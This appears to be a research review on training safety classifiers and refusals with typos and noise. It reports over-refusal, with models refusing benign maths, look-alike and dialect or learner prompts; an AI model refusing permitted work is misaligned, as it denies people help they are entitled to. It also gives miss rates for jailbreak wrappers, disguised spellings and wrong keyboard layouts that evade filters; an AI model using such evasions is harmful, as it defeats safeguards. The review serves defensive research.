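Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves robustness to both ordinary noise and disturbances crafted to fool the recogniser, and that it should be standard practice. The recognisers that gained most in ordinary noise also became somewhat harder to fool, and the crafted disturbances had to be three to four decibels louder relative to the speech. But the protection against these disturbances was slight. The first seq2seq model made 41% fewer errors in noise, yet about three-quarters of the crafted disturbances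 still worked on it, and nearly all of them worked on the other three designs.

Someone who misspells a word to get past a filter is choosing the error, even if they don't use a program to find the best one. A refusal model that handles random typos well might therefore protect people who type carelessly, such as a distressed user asking about self-harm, but still fail when someone keeps rewriting the same request.

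## What happens when noise is added to safety training?

No published experiment appears to have added typos to a chat model's refusal data and measured how its refusals changed. The direct evidence comes from one probe, a few guard models and some older toxicity classifiers, all of which classify prompts instead of answering them. These systems have to recognise many of the same harmful requests as a chat model, so their results are relevant to refusals.

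### Training a probe on typos

David and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on a probe that flags a message as malicious if a weighted sum of Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the message exceeds a threshold. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including jailbreaks, requests for harmful help and attempts to override an application's instructions. The rest were ordinary text such as emails, coding tasks and customer-service questions. The researchers split the prompts into five equal parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four.

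A program made up to five small edits to each test message, or 3.3 on average:

- a full stop in place of the final question mark
- a slip to a neighbouring key in the last word
- a similar slip in a word at least three positions earlier
- a capital letter just before a punctuation mark, as if the user had pressed shift too early
- a missing or extra full stop at the end

The table shows the share of malicious messages that the probe caught when its threshold wrongly flagged 1% of benign ones.

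| Probe | Clean, % | With typos, % | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean messages | 97.4 | 85.4 | 12.0 |
| Trained on messages with typos | 97.5 | 93.8 | 3.7 |
| Trained on clean messages, reading after a fixed suffix | 99.3 | 98.7 | 0.6 |

Typos raised the share of malicious messages that the original probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%. Training on typos lowered that share to 6.2%, reversing about 70% of the increase without hurting performance on clean messages. With a looser threshold that flags 5% of benign messages, typos raised the original probe's miss rate by only 2.8 points, so how much typos hurt detection depends heavily on how many false alarms a developer will accept.

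David and colleagues reset the threshold for each condition so that the probe always flagged exactly 1% of the benign messages in that condition. The 12-point loss is therefore not just the result of a badly placed threshold, but the results also cannot show a rise in false alarms. A deployed probe has a single threshold, which the developer may well have set on clean text. In the original probe, typos lowered the scores of malicious messages by 0.053 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised those of benign messages by 0.021. One benign message in 20 gained at least 0.185, which could be enough to trigger a false alarm. David and colleagues do not give these figures for the typo-trained probe, so its effect on benign users is unknown.

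Thresholds set on clean text have also failed outside safety. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) found that an accuracy guarantee calibrated on clean text did not hold for text with ordinary typing noise, although training with noise improved accuracy on noisy text.

### New combinations of familiar errors

The 70% recovery is weak evidence of transfer because the test mostly contained new combinations of familiar errors. During training, the program used four groups of edits: a slip in the last word, a missing or extra final full stop, an early capital, and a changed punctuation mark at the end. It applied each group with 50% probability and gave every message at least one edit. This allows 15 combinations, so about one message in 15 would get all four edits if it had the necessary words and punctuation.

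Four of the five test edits belong to these groups. The fifth was absent from training, but it is the same kind of slip placed earlier in the message. Neither training nor testing included deleted letters, swapped letters or phonetic spellings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about kinds of noise left out of training.

Training on an edit did not always remove its effect. The typo-trained probe caught between 95.5% and 98.0% of malicious messages with most single edits, but only 93.8% when a slash replaced the final full stop, even though its training data included that edit. This is as low as its score on the full set of five edits. David and colleagues do not report the original probe's scores on each edit, so we can't tell how much the training helped with each one.

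The typo-trained probe was also tested only on edits near the end of the message. Nobody has checked whether the new training also reduces the original probe's 6.9-point loss from typos in every second word. It might not, because most of the training edits changed the last word or the punctuation next to it. People who type carelessly make mistakes throughout a message, so testing for those mistakes matters more for ordinary users than testing another combination of errors at the end.

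More encouragingly, the typo-trained probe did as well as the original probe on clean messages, even though it saw none in training. By contrast, the speech recogniser that Balam and colleagues trained without clean speech failed badly on clean recordings. The results probably differ because one to four edits leave most of a message intact, whereas room echo changes a whole recording.

### Reading the message a few tokens later

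David and colleagues' best fix for this probe did not involve noisy training data. The effect of a typo on the activations fades within about ten tokens, so they moved the point at which the probe reads:

1. The model processes the user's message and stores its intermediate results.
2. A program adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens, marked as coming from the system instead of the user.
3. The probe reads the activations at the end of this suffix.
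4. The program discards the suffix, and the model answers the original message.

They retrained the probe on clean messages to read at the new position. Typos then lowered its performance by only 0.6 points, about a sixth of the loss that remained after training on typos. The method doesn't require a developer to guess which errors users will make. It added less than 4 milliseconds when the model processed one request at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. As with the typo-trained probe, the published results cover only the edits near the end.

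Where the probe read mattered more than the size of the classifier. A small neural network reading at the original position lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the linear probe. Without any noisy training, a probe that learns which tokens in the whole message to weight most heavily lost 0.5 points with the edits near the end and 3.8 with typos in every second word. Developers can often choose where a probe reads, so they have a probe-specific alternative to augmentation. The suffix cannot correct a changed refusal, because it is not part of the input when the model writes its answer.

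### Typos compared with unfamiliar datasets

The results so far come from prompts that resemble the training data, because each of the 29 datasets contributed to both training and testing. David and colleagues also trained the probe on 28 datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Seven datasets contain both malicious and benign prompts, which makes it possible to calculate the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures are for the original linear probe, without typo training.

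| Dataset left out of training | Clean, % | Typos near the end, % | Typo in every second word, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 93.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |
| Jailbreak Classification | 82.4 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 44.8 | 43.6 | 32.4 |
| Deepset | 34.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Qualifire | 14.4 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| BIPIA | 2.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| AgentDojo | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Average | 38.9 | 35.4 | 33.6 |

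On clean prompts, the average of 38.9% is 58.5 points below the probe's 97.4% on familiar datasets, a drop nearly five times the 12-point loss from typos. The comparison is rough because the average gives seven datasets equal weight, while the 97.4% pools all 29. Still, any adjustment seems very unlikely to make typos the larger problem.

The average loss from typos is smaller here, at 3.5 points, mainly because a probe that already catches almost nothing can't get much worse. On the two datasets where the probe still worked well, typos near the end lowered its score by 8.1 and 11.2 points. Typos are therefore still a problem on unfamiliar prompts whenever the probe works well enough to be useful.

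With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the linear probe also wrongly flagged benign prompts from unfamiliar sources, including 99.6% of those in one collection of conversations about using software tools and 92.7% in another. It caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. David and colleagues think the probe learns a mixture of users' intent and each dataset's writing style. If so, adding typos to the same 29 datasets would leave most of the problem in place, because each misspelled copy would keep the style of its source.

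On unfamiliar datasets, the suffix raised the probe's average on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but the loss from typos also grew, from 3.5 to 4.5 points. The probe with the suffix still did better on misspelled prompts, at about 42.7% against 35.4% without it. David and colleagues did not run the typo-trained probe on unfamiliar datasets, so its 70% recovery applies only to prompts from familiar sources.

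### A guard model trained on altered text

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report the most informative results on a guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to label Russian and English text as safe or unsafe. Of their 464,092 training examples, 38,729 were copies that a program had altered in one of eight ways, such as inserting symbols or writing Russian in Latin letters. They altered both safe and unsafe examples and kept the original labels. Some alterations are closer to deliberate disguise than to typing errors, but one reproduces the common mistake of typing Russian words with the keyboard set to English, which produces strings of Latin letters and punctuation.

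The test set for the guard contained 345 harmful and 450 benign requests in Russian, matched by topic. Each request appeared in a clean version and eight altered ones, five of which used alterations from the training data.

| Version of the request | In training? | Harmful missed, % | Benign flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Inserted symbols | yes | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Replaced symbols | yes | 12.2 | 12.7 |
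| Random capitals | yes | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| Latin letters | yes | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | yes | 12.5 | 26.2 |
| All lower case | no | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| All capitals | no | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Informal rewriting | no | 30.7 | 10.7 |

The robustness gap for informal rewriting is 26.6 points, against 4.0 to 9.5 points for the alterations in the training data. Informal rewriting may change words as well as spelling, which would make it harder for the guard to handle, but it is probably also the closest of the eight alterations to how people write in a hurry. The other two held-out alterations caused few extra misses, possibly because the training data included random capitals. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that networks perform better on damage that resembles what they were trained on.

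Even familiar alterations caused many false alarms. The noise-trained guard flagged a quarter of benign requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, about five times as many as when the same requests were typed normally. It still performs worse on altered prompts than on clean ones, both harmful and benign.

The table can't show how much the noisy training helped, because there is no otherwise identical guard trained without it. A separate comparison with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard of the same size, gives a rough idea. On the same harmful requests, altering the text raised the share missed from 5% to 13% for the noise-trained guard and from 14% to 21% for Qwen3Guard. The noise-trained guard missed fewer requests in both versions, but its miss rate rose by at least as many percentage points. The comparison is weak evidence about noise augmentation itself, because the two guards differ in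 much of their training data and Oblakov and colleagues used this test set during development.

### Cross-noise tests and a persistent trade-off

Oblakov and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of noise with an earlier version of the guard. When they removed the wrong-keyboard examples from its training data, the share of harmful requests it missed when the text was typed in the wrong layout rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. The other alterations remained in the training data but did not prepare the guard for wrong-keyboard text.

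Even a slightly inaccurate simulation caused problems. At one stage, the program that made the training examples handled a few Cyrillic letters differently from the program that made the test, and the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the wrong layout. After the developers matched the two programs and rebalanced the altered examples, it missed 12.5%. The versions also differed in other ways, so the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement. But the improvement is large enough to suggest that the guard had learned a particular substitution table rather than how to read the wrong layout in general.

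The developers then faced a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. An intermediate version missed only 6.1% of harmful requests in the wrong layout but flagged 35.8% of benign ones. Rebalancing the noisy training examples raised misses to 12.5% and lowered false alarms to 26.2%. The developers rejected a later version that was trained further to reduce false alarms. It flagged 22.2% of benign requests in the wrong layout, but misses on altered harmful requests in general rose from 9.7% to 11.6%.

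None of the six rounds of additional data lowered both kinds of error on altered text, and neither did the one change to the training objective. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger guard model might avoid the trade-off.

Outside safety, Tao and colleagues also found that training on character noise made their sentence-embedding models more robust only to character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise helped just as much with character noise and preserved robustness to changed words. That suggests using varied noise in training, but Oblakov and colleagues used eight kinds of alteration and still had trouble with informal rewriting.

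ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes adding typing errors, other character noise, paraphrases and reordered sentences to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Its main benchmark scores do not separate clean prompts from noisy ones or isolate the effect of the added noise.

### Earlier work on toxicity classifiers

Researchers tried the same remedy on toxic-comment classifiers before chatbots became common. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019) simulated people who disguise abusive words to get past a filter. A program found words associated with toxicity, then scrambled their letters, replaced letters with similar-looking characters or substituted a similarly spelled word. It also added repeated stretches of harmless text. Ten people rated the toxicity of original and altered comments, and their ratings of the two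 sets showed no statistically significant difference, so the original labels still seemed appropriate.

The table shows the share of toxic comments that a classifier based on BERT caught.

| Training and test | Wikipedia comments, % | Tweets, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean test | 91.4 | 72.1 |
| Clean training, altered test | 60.4 | 34.2 |
| Altered training, altered test | 76.5 | 44.6 |

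Training on altered text recovered about half of the loss on Wikipedia comments and a quarter on tweets. It also lowered F1 on clean text, from 68.5 to 65.3 for Wikipedia comments and from 73.0 to 68.5 for tweets. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the classifiers overfitted to the training noise.

Some of the gains in detection came with more false alarms. When character changes were the only noise in the training and test data, the share of toxic Wikipedia comments caught rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, but F1 fell from 60.0 to 58.8, which implies that the share of flagged comments that were toxic fell from about 59% to 51%. The classifier also got slightly better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, so the extra detection didn't come only from flagging more comments.

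Kurita and colleagues used the same kinds of alteration and the same list of toxic words in training and testing, so they did not test transfer to other noise. They warn that someone trying to evade the filter could choose different words to disguise. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) later reported that adversarial training could make a toxicity detector more robust even to unseen attacks, though the attacks changed whole words instead of spelling.

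### What a test on refusals would have to separate

The closest experiment on a chat model's own refusals varied the wording of requests rather than their spelling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that adding past-tense requests to the refusal data taught the model to refuse harmful requests it had missed in that form, but wrong refusals rose with the share of refusal data.

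Noise augmentation can accidentally raise the share of refusals in the training data. In the recipe that Lu and colleagues tested, 1,000 of the 21,000 training examples were refusals, or 4.8%. If a developer added four misspelled copies of each refusal and left the other examples alone, the share would rise to 20%. The model might then refuse more benign prompts because of the typos, the extra refusals, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by training a second model with four extra clean copies of each refusal instead. A third model, trained with four misspelled copies of each benign prompt as well as each refusal, would keep the share at 4.8%.

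A test on refusals would also need to check the model's helpful answers. Training David and colleagues' probe on typos did not change Llama's parameters, so it could not affect what the model wrote. Refusal training does change the parameters, and if it makes the model wrongly refuse more often, a developer can't fix that by resetting a threshold, as they could with a probe.

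## Can spelling errors themselves become a reason to refuse?

If a developer adds typos only to harmful prompts, the model can lower its training loss by refusing anything misspelled, whether or not the request is harmful. Checking the labels one by one would not reveal the problem, because every refusal is the right answer to its prompt.

### How a typo becomes evidence of harm

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training prompts are harmful. A developer adds typos to half of the harmful prompts, and 1% of the 900 benign ones happen to contain typos too. The data then has 50 misspelled harmful prompts and 9 misspelled benign ones, so

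P(harmful | misspelled) = 50 / (50 + 9) ≈ 85%

For a correctly spelled prompt, the probability of being harmful is 50/941, or about 5%. If typos were equally common in harmful and benign prompts, the probability would be 10% with or without typos, and spelling would not help the model predict harm.

A model also reads the words, of course. If typos fall at random within each group, the two kinds of evidence combine as

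odds of harm = odds from the words alone × (typo rate in harmful prompts / typo rate in benign prompts)

The ratio in this example is 50. If a request's wording suggests a 0.01% chance that it is harmful, a typo raises that chance to 0.5%, and a sensible model would still answer. If the wording suggests a 5% chance, a typo raises it to 72%. The extra refusals would therefore fall mainly on benign requests that already resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a Python process.

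Misspelling can be a sign of harm, since some people misspell words to get past filters. But harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that half of those contain deliberate misspellings, and that one benign request in eight contains a typo. A misspelled request would then be harmful about 0.4% of the time, and a model that had learned to put that probability at 85% would overestimate it by a factor of about 200.

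### Harmless words that lead to refusals

Something similar happens with wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that a model learns to associate with refusing. One example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The harm lies in the deception, but the prompt also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Because the model learns to refuse the whole prompt, it can come to associate those phrases with refusing too.

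To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refuses very little, refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After training on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all of the rewritten ones. It also refused 96% of much looser paraphrases, which had dropped many of the original details.

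The usual remedy is to include benign prompts in the training. Xue and colleagues write the combined loss as

L = α · Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The first sum covers harmful prompts x_h with refusals y_r, and the second covers benign prompts x_b with helpful answers y_a. A higher α puts more weight on refusing. With α at 0.2, the model still refused 71% of the rewritten prompts.

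They then compared Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 benign instructions, with 248 benign prompts made from the refusal triggers. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Benign training data | School maths (GSM8K) refused, % | Everyday requests (Koala) refused, % | Benign but sensitive requests (OR-Bench) refused, % | Harmful requests (SorryBench) not refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
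| No safety training | 0 | 5 | 16.83 | 85.71 |
| About 22,000 generic prompts | 95.75 | 57.22 | 99.85 | 1.36 |
| 248 matched prompts | 0.99 | 21.11 | 59.21 | 7.95 |

The matched prompts prevented most of the damage on maths, but they also let more harmful requests through. In this table, every benign refusal rate is higher than before safety training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level. They also count refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss a polite evasion.

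Refusing nearly every maths problem is an extreme result that depends on the training recipe. With the same generic prompts, an uncensored Qwen 2.5 refused 30% of the maths problems, and the Llama model refused none when the team trained it with reinforcement learning. The two benign sets also differ in size and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching.

A second experiment isolates this effect better. Xue and colleagues rewrote the benign prompts to match the originals less closely, allowing them to omit either one detail or several. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with one omission allowed and to 60% with several, while the share of SorryBench requests the model complied with fell from 8% to about 4%. Benign examples seem to protect best against over-refusal when they closely resemble the harmful ones.

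None of these experiments involved typos, so we can only infer that their results apply to spelling. A phrase such as "Can you help me" produces the same tokens each time, but each misspelling splits a word differently. To use typos as a trigger, a model would need some general signal that text is misspelled. The Korean study of typing errors suggests that one exists.

The refusals themselves may also encourage shortcuts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the answers in a safety dataset into a stock apology and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. When trained on the apology followed by the explanation, the model answered 39% of the benign but harmful-sounding questions in the XSTest test. It answered 71% when trained on the explanation alone, and 80% when that explanation named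 the specific request. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% on two tests.

Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make models rely on superficial cues. A developer who makes several misspelled copies of each harmful prompt and gives them all the same one-line refusal would turn the misspellings into such a cue. An explanation that names the request would be harder to produce from the typos alone, though nobody has tested this on misspelled prompts.

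### Four kinds of training example

A developer can remove the shortcut by adding typos to benign prompts at the same rate. For the 1,000 prompts above, the training data would look like this:

| | Correctly spelled | Misspelled | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 50 | Refusal |
| Benign | 450 | 450 | Help |

The share of harmful prompts needs to be the same among misspelled prompts as among clean ones. If 6% of the clean prompts are harmful, using 50 misspelled harmful prompts and 50 misspelled benign ones would not achieve this. Half of the misspelled prompts would be harmful, so a typo would still be a strong reason to refuse.

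The typos should also be similar in harmful and benign prompts. If the program garbles the most dangerous word in each harmful prompt but random words in benign ones, a model can predict the label from the typo's position. If harmful prompts are shorter and every prompt gets three typos, the harmful ones will have more typos per word, which also predicts the label. When David and colleagues trained their probe on typos, they edited every message, malicious or benign, so the presence of an edit could not predict the label. But some of their edits are only possible in certain messages. For example, a program can replace a final question mark only if there is one, and questions may be more common in one group.

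A developer can check for these problems by training a small classifier to predict the label only from features of the misspellings, such as the number and positions of unknown words. If the classifier does better than guessing from the overall share of harmful prompts, the language model could learn the same pattern. The check should cover the whole training mix, because real users' typos may be concentrated in the general-purpose data.

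The test data needs the same four groups. Some of the benign prompts should resemble harmful requests, since a shortcut may not visibly change how the model responds to a recipe request or a maths problem.

Adding noise to safe and unsafe training text at equal rates does not guarantee that a model will treat noisy requests the same as clean ones. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard model on altered versions of both safe and unsafe text, but it still flagged many benign requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. A typo can hide the word that makes a request harmless, which leaves the model less certain even if it has no bias against typos themselves.

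### What matched benign examples have achieved

The same problem arises when training models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in role-play or a hypothetical story. A model trained on these wrappers only around harmful requests may learn to refuse role-play. The WildJailbreak dataset therefore includes long role-play prompts that resemble jailbreaks but contain a harmless request.

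Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much such look-alikes help. They gave 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts to each of two Llama models, collected 64 answers per prompt and had three guard models judge them. They kept the prompts that sometimes produced a harmful answer, then trained each model on the hardest half, using its own safe answers as targets. In a second version, they alternated these jailbreaks with an equal number of benign look-alikes.

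| Model and training | Jailbreaks that worked, % | Benign look-alikes refused, % | Ordinary benign prompts refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Jailbreaks only | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |

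Training on jailbreaks alone made both models refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding these look-alikes to the training data reversed more than half of the increase in refusals for the larger model and about a third for the smaller one. Both models still refused at least twice as many look-alikes as they had before training. Gupta and colleagues did not try mixing the jailbreaks with ordinary benign prompts, so some of the improvement may come from adding benign examples of any kind.

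*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. Its method, WIFA, puts 250 harmful and 500 benign requests into the same seven kinds of wrapper, such as a thriller novel or an academic project. The model is trained to restate the request without its wrapper and then give its original answer to that request. In the table, the harmful test requests are in altered forms such as slang or code, and the benign ones are OR-Bench's sensitive-sounding questions.

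| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Altered harmful requests refused, % | Benign requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Wrapped harmful requests only | 38.7 | 65.6 |
| Plus plain benign requests | 40.8 | 72.7 |
| Plus benign requests in the same wrappers | 43.6 | 76.0 |
| Plus plain benign requests, with restated requests | 47.5 | 52.9 |
| Plus wrapped benign requests, with restated requests | 63.6 | 69.7 |

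Over-refusal was slightly higher when benign requests were put in the same wrappers than when they were left plain, and it was lowest with no benign requests at all. This is only limited evidence against the four-cell design, because OR-Bench's questions have no wrappers and the shared wrappers should mainly help with wrapped benign requests. The equivalent mistake with typos would be to train on misspelled benign prompts and then test only on clean ones.

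The benign requests also differed in subject from the harmful requests in the training data. One asks how to reduce air pollution, which is easy to distinguish from a harmful request. Xue and colleagues matched the subject but not the form. Together, the two results suggest that a developer should match both, for instance by pairing a misspelled request to forge an identity card with an equally misspelled question about replacing a lost one.

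Restating the request helped in both versions. For typos, the equivalent would be to write out the corrected request before answering. When Wu and colleagues also penalised the model for treating versions of the same request differently, over-refusal fell to 17.4%, below the original model's rate.

Matched examples may work better for detectors, which only have to classify a prompt. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a harmful-request detector wrongly flagged 78% of benign prompts in jailbreak wrappers. After training with difficult benign examples, it flagged none.

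### Who would bear the cost

If typos became a reason to refuse, people who make more of them would be refused more often. In Náplava and colleagues' collections, the share of words with errors ranges from 4.7% for native-speaking students to 22.1% for language learners. If errors were independent, a 15-word prompt would have a 51% chance of containing at least one error if written by the students and a 98% chance if written by the learners. Suppose that a model refuses 4% of clean benign prompts and 14% of those with an error, as in the invented example at the start. The students would then be refused 9% of the time and the learners 14%. The difference would be larger if each additional error made a refusal more likely.

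People with dyslexia would probably be affected in the same way, since dyslexia makes spelling difficult even for careful writers. The studies below do not include people with dyslexia and provide only indirect evidence about the other groups.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It sometimes explained that a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

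GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase, and all three models are now old. The biographies also stated the users' background outright, and a language model wrote most of them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat a harmless question differently because of who seems to be asking, but not that misspellings have this effect.

In a follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effects of users' stated identity and their dialect separately. They asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. Some instructions stated the user's identity in standard English, while others were written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with spellings such as "wif" for "with", or in Singlish. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, so the results below are for Gemma 3 12B. These results count evasive answers, such as asking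 for the full prompt, which made up 98% of the failures to respond.

| Instruction | Evasive answers, % |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.3 |
| AAVE | 5.3 |
| Singlish | 0.7 |
| Standard English, "I'm Black" | 28.6 |

The "dialect jailbreak" that Haq and Saldías describe, in which writing in dialect makes the model less evasive, is based on a comparison with prompts that state an identity. AAVE did not reduce evasion compared with plain standard English, and the one-point difference is small enough to be chance. Stating a White or Singaporean identity also produced evasive answers about 19% of the time on average, so much of the effect seems to come from adding any biography. Only the instruction was in dialect, and it had the same wording every time, so the result may not apply to whole messages in natural dialect.

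*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found a small difference in refusals. When asked to judge the people who wrote tweets, Llama 3.1 8B refused for 42% of tweets in AAVE and 39% of those in standard English. Fine-tuning the model to treat the dialects alike lowered the rates to 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap hardly changed in percentage points, but the refusal rate for AAVE was now nearly twice the rate for standard English. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused. The dialect was in the tweets being judged, not in the user's request.

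There is more evidence that badly written prompts lead to worse answers than that they lead to extra refusals. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the translations. Answer quality, scored out of five, rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency on a four-point scale. The models did not copy misspellings into their answers, but their answers did reflect weak organisation and vocabulary in the prompts. Some of the loss in quality may come from meaning lost in translation, since human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of five for preserving meaning.

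Spelling mattered more in translation tasks. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* simulated user errors and found that spelling errors did the most harm. They often made the models worse at following the instruction rather than making the translation itself less accurate. The equivalent safety failure would be missing the part of a request that makes it acceptable, such as a statement that the user owns the account.

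Some models already respond differently depending on the user's identity and fluency, so adding noise only to harmful training prompts could make an existing disadvantage worse. This evidence doesn't show that current models refuse people for misspelling words. Developers should report refusals of benign prompts separately for second-language writers, people with dyslexia and fast typists, testing each group's natural errors at the rate that group makes them.

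### When the right answer is a question

Noise can also make a prompt so ambiguous that neither a refusal nor an answer is clearly right. "How do I make a bom?" could be about a bomb or about a BOM, the bill of materials that manufacturers use to list parts. If a program produced this prompt by adding noise to a question about bombs and kept the refusal, the model would learn to refuse an engineer asking about a BOM. It would learn to guess the harmless meaning if the program instead started from the engineer's question and kept the helpful answer.

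Models rarely misread prompts with light noise. In the tests by David and colleagues, the judge found that the three models understood all 150 lightly misspelled benign prompts. With a typo in every second word, the models misread 16 of the 150.

One solution is to train the model to ask what the user meant. Among the safety instructions that *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) lists is "If intent is unclear and safety-relevant, ask one clarifying question." Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that answering a harmful request costs 10 units, refusing a benign one costs 1, and asking a question costs 0.2. If the request is harmful with probability p, and the user's reply settles the matter, the expected costs are

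- answering: 10p
- refusing: 1 − p
- asking: 0.2

Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2% and 80%. If the loss from asking a question were more than about 0.91 units, asking would never be the best choice. The calculation overstates the benefit of asking in one respect, because a user with harmful intent can lie in reply.

To choose the target response for a misspelled training prompt, a developer could show the prompt to several readers, without the original, and ask what it means. If they agree on the original meaning, the original answer should remain the target. If they disagree but every reading calls for a refusal, the target should be a refusal. The target should be a clarifying question only when the readings call for different responses. The developer should apply this rule to harmful and benign prompts alike, or the model will learn to use clarifying questions as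 another shortcut.

Clarifying questions also take up users' time. Most of the evasive answers that Haq and Saldías counted were no harsher than a request for more information, but the user still did not get the sentence they had asked for. An experiment on misspelled prompts should therefore count clarifying questions separately from refusals and answers. Otherwise, a model that asked users to retype every misspelled prompt could appear never to refuse.

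## What might work better than adding more noisy examples?

A developer who adds noise to refusal data has to guess which errors users will make and supply the right answer to every corrupted prompt. Consistency training removes the second task by taking the answer from the model, but the developer still has to choose the errors. David and colleagues point out that a fixed suffix for a probe needs no list of errors. A model that reads bytes instead of tokens doesn't need one either. Most safety experiments on consistency changed how a request was worded or framed, so we can only infer how well the results apply to spelling.

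### Training a model to match its own answer

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use this procedure:

1. Take a clean prompt x.
2. Record the answer y₀ that the current model gives to it.
3. Change the wording or framing to get c(x), which makes the same request.
4. Train the model to give y₀ in response to c(x).

The loss is −log p(y₀ | c(x)), the same as in noise augmentation except that y₀ comes from the model instead of a dataset. The stability loss in OCR research is similar, but it compared probabilities over a few labels instead of training on a written answer.

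A second version matches the model's internal states. Let h(l, t, x) be the activation vector at layer l and token t for prompt x, and h₀ the same vector before training. The loss is the average over layers and tokens of

‖h(l, t, c(x)) − h₀(l, t, x)‖²

Irpan and colleagues apply this loss only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable. That could be a problem when a typo comes late in a message. If the typo is in the last word, the prompts share little after it beyond the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

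Consistency training could help benign users too. Suppose a model refuses 95% of clean harmful prompts and 4% of clean benign ones. If consistency training on both groups worked perfectly, the model would refuse the same 95% and 4% when the prompts contained typos, but it would not improve on either figure. The training could also remove useful differences between answers to clean and noisy prompts. When David and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", it first said that the user probably meant France. Training on the clean answer would discourage that clarification.

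### Effects on refusals and capability

Irpan and colleagues built their refusal data from harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when the framing changed. This gave 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For comparison, they fine-tuned on answers from the previous generation of models, much as a developer might reuse an old refusal dataset.

The table averages two tests of reframed harmful requests and two of benign requests that look harmful. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test described earlier.

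| Model and training | Harmful answered, % | Benign refused, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 66.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Older model's answers | 11.8 | 23.4 | 81.1 |
| Own answers | 14.7 | 8.8 | 82.7 |
| Own internal states | 47.5 | 2.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 57.5 | 6.2 | – |
| Older model's answers | 12.6 | 15.0 | 84.9 |
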